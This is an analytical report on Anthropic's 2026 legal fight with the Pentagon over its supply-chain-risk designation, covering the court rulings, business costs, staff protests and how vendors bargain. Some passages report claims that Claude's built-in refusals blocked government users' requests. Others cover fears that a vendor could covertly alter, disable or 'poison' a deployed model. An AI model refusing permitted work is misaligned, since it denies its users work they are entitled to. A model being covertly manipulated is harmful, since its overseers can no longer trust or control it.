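Lin's main finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking. To prove retaliation, a company must show that the Constitution protects what it said, that the punishment would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the punishment. The government argued that a contract negotiation is not speech. Lin answered that Anthropic had been debating how the state should use frontier AI, and that this is a public question even when it comes up in a contract.

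She relied largely on the government's own words as evidence of its motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, dated one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

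The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin rejected this partly because the Pentagon had accepted the two limits for two years without complaint. But the demand for all lawful uses was new, so that earlier tolerance is weak evidence of how officials would have reacted to a quiet refusal. Her point about proportion is stronger, because a dispute over two contract terms does not explain why Trump barred Claude from agencies with no military role, or why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from private firms.

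Lin also found that the government should have let Anthropic respond before acting. Anthropic could have explained that it has no technical means of disabling or altering Claude during an operation, the main danger raised in Michael's memo. Michael repeated the claim that Anthropic might do this to the court on 17 March but left it out of a second declaration a week later. By the summer, the government's lawyers were arguing instead that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" future version. Lin saw no urgency in that risk either, because the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it.

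Her reading of the 2010 law matters most to other vendors. She took an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system to mean someone who acts covertly, for example by planting malicious code. A vendor that openly insists on its terms does not fit that description, even if it refuses to compromise.

Hegseth had also skipped steps. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Hegseth's six letters to congressional committees left out the discussion of milder measures that the law requires.

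At a hearing, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no when asked whether officials could end a contract purely to stop criticism of the president. Although Anthropic won in part, Lin rejected its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and her ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude or keep using it.

### The Washington case

Under the 2018 law, a supplier has 60 days from notice of its exclusion to petition the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed its petition on the day it sued in San Francisco. On 8 April three judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's supply of AI during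 a war (quoted in Clearinghouse's lawsuit database, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic spent the summer with one designation suspended and the other in force.

The same judges issued their final decision on 25 September in the D.C. Circuit case *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, Neomi Rao joined him and Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

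Anthropic argued that the 2018 law is aimed at hostile states and other bad actors. The majority disagreed, based on the verbs in the law's definition, according to the Computer and Communications Industry Association's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Katsas took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Neither meaning requires secrecy or a bad motive. He focused on what Anthropic does, "not *why* Anthropic does it".

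The majority then found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision. It noted that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). It also mentioned a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation.

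Lin had drawn different conclusions from what appear to be some of the same events. She treated the refusals at the CDC as a problem that Anthropic had fixed in the commercial model, and noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to the operation. The two courts were partly answering different questions. Lin considered whether Anthropic might sabotage the Pentagon, for which there is very little evidence, while the majority considered whether Claude might fail to do what the Pentagon wanted, as any model trained to refuse some requests might.

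On speech, the majority concluded that the Pentagon acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for regulating AI. It also found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion. Katsas wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks.

Henderson thought Congress wrote the 2018 law to stop "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". The definition partly supports her reading, because "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage, and readers normally take such a phrase to mean more of the same. But Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which suggests that it did not require malice for the others, so the text alone doesn't settle whether she was right. Frazier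 (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the majority's rule gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's.

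The court had not announced a decision on the petition by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are few to base a forecast on. The designation remains in force while the petition is pending.

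### When the objection is to behaviour

The September ruling should worry a vendor that, unlike Anthropic, accepted every lawful use but objected to making its model refuse less or sound more certain.

Under the majority's definitions, a developer that trains a model to decline certain requests has skilfully arranged how the product works, and the model then declines to allow something. Neither good intentions nor openness about the refusals is a defence. In his judicial opinion, Katsas also wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, as Reuters reported, which is the same danger as Michael's halted agent.

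The judges had shown the same concern at the hearing in May. "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," Katsas said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao called the model "a fundamental black box". Both remarks are about how a model behaves, so they would apply equally to a vendor that had signed the all-lawful-purposes clause. So built-in refusals could probably count as a supply-chain risk under the 2018 law if the defence secretary decided that they did.

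Hedging is a harder case for the government. A model that puts the chance of an attack at 30% and lists the missing evidence has not declined to do anything. The Pentagon would have to argue that the vendor manipulated the system by training it to be cautious. The phrase "skillfully arrange" is broad enough to cover that, but it would also cover training a model to be accurate, so a court would probably look for a way to limit its meaning.

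The judges upheld a decision about a company that had refused a contract term. The ruling has not yet been extended to a model's behaviour alone, and there is no public case of the Pentagon designating a vendor on that ground. A vendor could reduce the risk of designation by disclosing what its model refuses and letting the Pentagon test it. In San Francisco, the government's lawyers said they feared that Anthropic would change Claude "surreptitiously" to suit its own moral and policy judgements, and disclosure at least addresses that fear.

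The majority's definition also fits almost every frontier developer. The government conceded to Lin that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model. OpenAI's classifiers give it a more direct way to interrupt an operation than Anthropic ever had with Claude Gov. If trained refusals are a supply-chain risk, so is OpenAI's safety stack, which the Pentagon allowed by contract.

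The law would then do little to separate risky vendors from safe ones, and the choice would depend on whom the secretary trusts. Henderson recognised this difficulty, writing that on the majority's reading, a contractor able to enforce limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. If a developer's talks with the Pentagon over refusal rates fail, the Pentagon may now be able to exclude it from defence systems.

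### The industry's warning and the government's answer

The trade association CCIA warns that the ruling turns a safeguard against foreign espionage into a "potentially coercive mechanism for federal procurement". It argues that the majority confused openly stated licence terms with hostile acts, and that technology firms can no longer judge which terms they may safely insist on. CCIA had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, so it is not neutral. Former judges, retired military officers, civil liberties groups and employees of OpenAI and Google had also filed in support of Anthropic. The only outside brief supporting the Pentagon came from a fellow at the America First Policy Institute.

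The government responds that a military must be able to rely on what it puts into its systems. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that the military "needs full access to Anthropic's models" if they are part of sensitive systems, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Government lawyers told Lin that the Pentagon has special expertise in predicting supply-chain risk and that judges should defer to it.

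That is a good reason to stop using Claude, but it does not explain why the Pentagon also needed a designation. The government said ordinary purchasing rules would not keep Anthropic out as a subcontractor. Lin pointed to a rule that already bars contractors from giving debarred companies subcontracts worth more than $45,000. But that rule exempts off-the-shelf commercial products, so the government may have a point, though Michael did not make that argument in his memo.

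The association's worry about uncertainty is easier to confirm. Lin's ruling still blocks the wider boycott, and contractors may use Claude for work unrelated to the military. Even so, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A cautious company may decide that tracking where it uses Claude is more trouble than replacing it, so a designated vendor can lose business that the law does not restrict.

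### Taking Claude out

In a memo, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days. Lin dates the memo 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the appeals court's opinion, dates it 6 March. Either way, the deadline fell at the start of September.

By Michael's own figures, the Pentagon missed the deadline. Vincent reported that when Michael gave his 90% estimate on 10 September, he also said that the Maven work had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. In mid-October, Constantin (2026) could still cite only that forecast in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The Pentagon has not publicly confirmed that it finished, or explained what the 90% measures.

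Accounts also conflict on what ended and when. Clearinghouse records that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the March notice. But over the summer the government's lawyers argued that Anthropic had suffered little harm because it had not yet lost its federal contracts. Lin said it still had them because of her injunction. She also cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in April. "Removal" therefore seems to describe Claude's departure from the military's main classified systems better than an end to all dealings with the company.

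The slow exit weakens the claim that the danger was urgent. For at least six months, the Pentagon kept running a product it had called an unacceptable threat. Officials could fairly reply that Claude was deeply embedded and that removing it overnight during a war would have been worse. But that also supports an orderly end to the contract, which Amodei had offered to help with before any designation.

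### A European buyer

A European government in the same dispute would have different powers, because the designation comes from American procurement law. The EU's AI Act has no equivalent for military suppliers. As Constantin (2026) points out in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, the Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European developer that refused a military use could rely only on its contract. A defence ministry that found a model too cautious could hold the vendor to the contract or find another supplier, and the vendor could not ask the Act's regulators for help. National procurement and emergency laws might still let a government exclude a supplier or compel it to deliver. A ministry that buys an American model also depends on decisions made in Washington. In June the US government ordered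 Anthropic to suspend two models, and developers in India lost access overnight.

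## What staff, customers and money do to the choice

The military contracts themselves are worth little to the companies that hold them. Anthropic's award of July 2025 had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, and the other three developers' awards had the same ceiling. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $100 billion in annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year), according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Anthropic's award, paid in full, would add about $100 million a year to that, or 0.1%.

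Anthropic was much smaller when it refused the Pentagon's terms. Its annualised revenue in February was about $14 billion, according to an article on Lightsource, so the award was worth at most 0.7% of its sales. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, the company takes in the award's two-year ceiling in slightly more than a day.

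### The business behind the contract

A refusal puts much more than the contract at risk. Before the dispute, Anthropic expected its public-sector sales to grow to several billion dollars a year within five years. Fortune (2026) reported in March that defence contractors also buy Claude for their own use, and that the supply-chain-risk designation requires them to certify that they don't use it in their Pentagon work.

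Anthropic also depends on companies that supply the Pentagon. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that nearly half of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic also rents computing capacity from SpaceX, at a cost that could reach $3.1 billion a month. All four companies supply the Pentagon's classified networks, so Hegseth's boycott threatened Anthropic's business with each of them. A developer deciding in February whether to refuse could not have counted on the government's lawyers later conceding that no statute supported the boycott.

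A scare among ordinary customers could also do lasting damage. Fried notes that many of Anthropic's customers pay by usage and make no long commitment, while its computing contracts last for years and require minimum payments. Anthropic would still owe those payments if nervous customers cut back, though it had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, which would cushion a bad year.

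AI developers have different amounts of government business at stake. Anthropic earns less than 1% of its revenue from contracts with government agencies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). SpaceX told investors that strong relationships with US agencies are critical to its business. This may partly explain why its subsidiary xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms so readily, since a quarrel over Grok could put SpaceX's much larger government contracts at risk.

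Agencies outside the Pentagon can hurt a developer too. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June, and the company disabled both for all its customers to be sure of complying. Fortune (2026) reported that while senior Anthropic staff were in Washington arguing against the restrictions, Hegseth posted that "every passing day" proved he had been right to expel the company. The department later lifted the restrictions. They were separate from the Pentagon's contract, but they show how much a developer can lose if officials turn against it.

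### What refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic executives said in court filings in March that the Pentagon's blacklisting could cost the company billions in sales and harm its reputation (The Standard, *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*).

| Business affected | Amount | What the executives reported |
|---|---|---|
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | Over $150 million a year | Immediate loss expected |
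| All public-sector sales expected in 2026 | Over $500 million a year | Could shrink or disappear if defence contractors left |
| A partner's work for the Food and Drug Administration | Over $100 million in expected sales | Partner switched to a rival model |
| Talks with financial institutions | About $180 million | Disrupted |
| One customer's contract | $15 million | Paused |
| A financial technology firm's contract | $10 million | Cut to $5 million |
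| Total revenue for 2026 | "Multiple billions" | Possible loss |

The smaller figures describe what had already happened, while the larger ones were forecasts. Anthropic had a reason to make those forecasts alarming because it was asking a judge for urgent help. The D.C. Circuit thought the financial risk was fairly limited.

Anthropic had been more reassuring to its customers. On 5 March, Amodei told them that the designation did not affect the vast majority of them, because it covered Claude only when used as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Four days later the company sued, and its finance chief, Krishna Rao, warned of multibillion-dollar losses. The two statements are compatible because the designation had a narrow legal reach, while Rao's estimate allowed for customers who might take a "maximal reading" of the government's actions. More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic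 with worries, and the financial technology firm said it was unwilling to spend more because of the "situation" with the Pentagon.

Anthropic also lost an investment worth hundreds of millions of dollars when 1789 Capital, a venture capital firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., pulled out. That was a small sum for a company that had recently raised $30 billion from other investors.

By contrast, consumers pushed Claude past ChatGPT on 28 February, the day after Trump's order, making it the most popular free app in Apple's American store, according to Lightsource. Anthropic's annualised revenue was close to $20 billion within days and had reached $47 billion by June, according to Particle News, a news aggregator. By October nearly 2,000 customers were each paying it at least $1 million a year.

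The evidence does not show that refusing was good for business. Anthropic's sales were already rising steeply before the dispute, and its coding assistant, Claude Code, was bringing in billions. App rankings are based on new downloads, many of them by people who never pay. Judge Lin also suspended most of the government's measures in March, so Anthropic never felt their full effect. The dispute may have slowed Anthropic's growth, or the publicity may have increased it. Quarterly growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz attributes mainly to unpopular models and stronger competition rather than to the Pentagon.

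Anthropic still warns in its prospectus that the dispute may lead customers to delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra contractual protections, whatever the courts decide (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies must list possible risks in a prospectus, so the warning is not evidence that customers are leaving. New shareholders will have little power to make Anthropic settle because, as Mowshowitz points out, a special class of shares leaves its founders largely in control.

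Accepting would have had drawbacks for Anthropic too. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company said that dropping its usage limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Nobody can put a dollar figure on that, but a company that recruits people by promising caution could lose some of them if it abandons that promise.

### What acceptance cost OpenAI and Google

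Before OpenAI signed its classified agreement, many of its employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's refusal and opposing the designation. After the deal, Leo Gao, who works on alignment at OpenAI, publicly dismissed its extra safeguards as "window dressing", Kahn reports. At least one senior employee resigned. In March, 38 employees of major AI companies told the court in San Francisco that the government's actions would discourage open debate among the people who best understand the technology.

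Users also protested. Critics started a campaign to persuade people to leave ChatGPT for Claude, and protesters wrote criticism of the deal in chalk outside OpenAI's offices. Claude rose in the app store rankings during the campaign, but news coverage alone could have produced many of those downloads. OpenAI has not published how many subscribers it lost. It renegotiated the deal's surveillance terms within days of signing.

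Google's staff achieved less, and the company kept a classified contract that many of them had opposed. More than 560 employees signed an open letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to refuse the deal, and the press reported the deal hours later, according to The Next Web. The letter later had about a thousand signatures, a researcher at Google DeepMind told Nolan. Alex Turner, then a research scientist there, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the agreement and called it "Shameful".

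Google's terms look weaker than OpenAI's on the available evidence, but they did not provoke a bigger backlash. OpenAI signed within hours of a rival's expulsion, when the dispute was leading the news, while Google signed two months later. Many Google employees did not know about the letter or the deal, because the company had never clearly told them. The DeepMind researcher suspected that Google was hoping "people have moved on and this is the new normal". If so, the first well-known company to sign takes most of the public backlash, and each later company has less to fear.

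A demand for a more assertive model would probably provoke less protest than the all-lawful-purposes clause did. Surveillance and autonomous weapons are easy to explain to ChatGPT subscribers, but it is harder to interest them in how often a military model hedges, especially when they use a different model and the government has redacted the relevant part of the contract. Specialists may notice anyway. Turner, for example, complained about Google's promise to modify its safety filters at the government's request.

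### Why Project Maven was different

In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven. Several resigned, and management gave up the contract. Nolan's account of the two protests suggests several reasons why staff had more influence then.

Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Maven, says that layoffs and cost-cutting have weakened technology workers, and that managers now think AI may be able to replace engineers. These workers had never been well organised, because companies had treated them well. In 2018 they could still put pressure on their employers by threatening to leave, but that threat is less effective against a company that is cutting jobs.

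Google also made organising harder. According to Laura Nolan, the company learned from Maven to crack down on internal discussion, closing many mailing lists and its internal social network. Employees now have fewer ways to learn that a contract exists or to find others who object to it.

Leaving Maven also carried less risk. Google gave up one contract, and the government did not retaliate by designating it a supply-chain risk. The government later gave Anthropic that label, which it had previously used only against firms it alleged were under foreign control. Google's managers can now cite Anthropic's treatment as evidence that refusing is dangerous.

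Staff may have more leverage over a demand to retrain a model than over contract wording. Executives and lawyers can accept a clause without researchers, but retraining requires people to choose the examples, run the training and test the result. Relatively few people can do this well, and they often work on safety, as Gao and Turner did. If enough of them refused, a company might struggle to deliver what it had promised. So far, staff have mostly protested through letters, public criticism and resignations.

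### When another vendor will do the work

Managers who want to accept a military contract often argue that the military will get what it wants anyway. When several vendors can supply the same network, one company's refusal affects who supplies the military more than what the military gets. Palantir's takeover of Maven and the removal of Claude both support this argument. Fortune reported that by mid-June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models and declared that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider".

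A made-up example shows when the argument works. Suppose the best model handles 80 of every 100 staff tasks well, two other vendors' models handle 78 and 77, and the best freely available model handles 60. If only the leading vendor refuses, the military loses 2 tasks in every 100 once it has switched. If only one of the other two refuses, it loses nothing. If all three refuse, it has to fall back on the freely available model and loses 20.

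One refusal can also matter a lot when a single model is far ahead. If the second-best model in the example handled only 60 tasks, the leader's refusal alone would leave the military able to do 20 fewer. Anthropic was partly in this position in February, when it was the only frontier developer on the classified networks, but its advantage lasted only until alternatives were installed and approved. A lead in capability could last longer. In August, six months after Trump's ban, Lin noted that the government was discussing work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos, in a range of sensitive contexts. Officials evidently wanted the model enough to deal with a company they were fighting in court.

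The argument also treats competing models as interchangeable, which is wrong if the customer cares about how a model behaves. In EdgeRunner's tests of public models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered far more of the veterans' questions than GPT 5.2 did. If the classified versions differed in the same way, replacing Claude with ChatGPT would have given the Pentagon a more reluctant model. If a cautious developer withdrew over a demand for overconfident analysis, the contract could go to a company with fewer objections, leaving the military with a less reliable model. A careful developer therefore has a reason to stay and bargain, provided it is prepared to walk away from terms it thinks dangerous.

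Joint refusal would give vendors much more bargaining power, but it is hard to arrange. OpenAI had said it shared Anthropic's red lines. If OpenAI had also held out on 27 February, xAI would have been the only frontier developer that had agreed to the Pentagon's terms for classified work, and officials would have had to choose between relying on Grok and reopening the talks. But each company gains by signing while its competitors hold out, and none can be sure the others will refuse. An explicit pact between competitors might also expose them to antitrust claims. Employees can coordinate more easily, as the letter backing Anthropic showed, but they don't decide whether their companies sign.

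Even one developer's refusal can affect what later vendors accept. The DeepMind researcher's main worry about Google's deal was that if every developer accepts the all-lawful-purposes clause now, the terms will be much harder to tighten when more capable systems arrive. Anthropic's refusal had a modest effect on OpenAI's terms. It drew attention to surveillance with commercially purchased data, and critics then pressed OpenAI until it added a limit. But the effect did not last. LawAI researcher Charlie Bullock reads the agreement Google signed eight weeks later as lacking even that guarantee.
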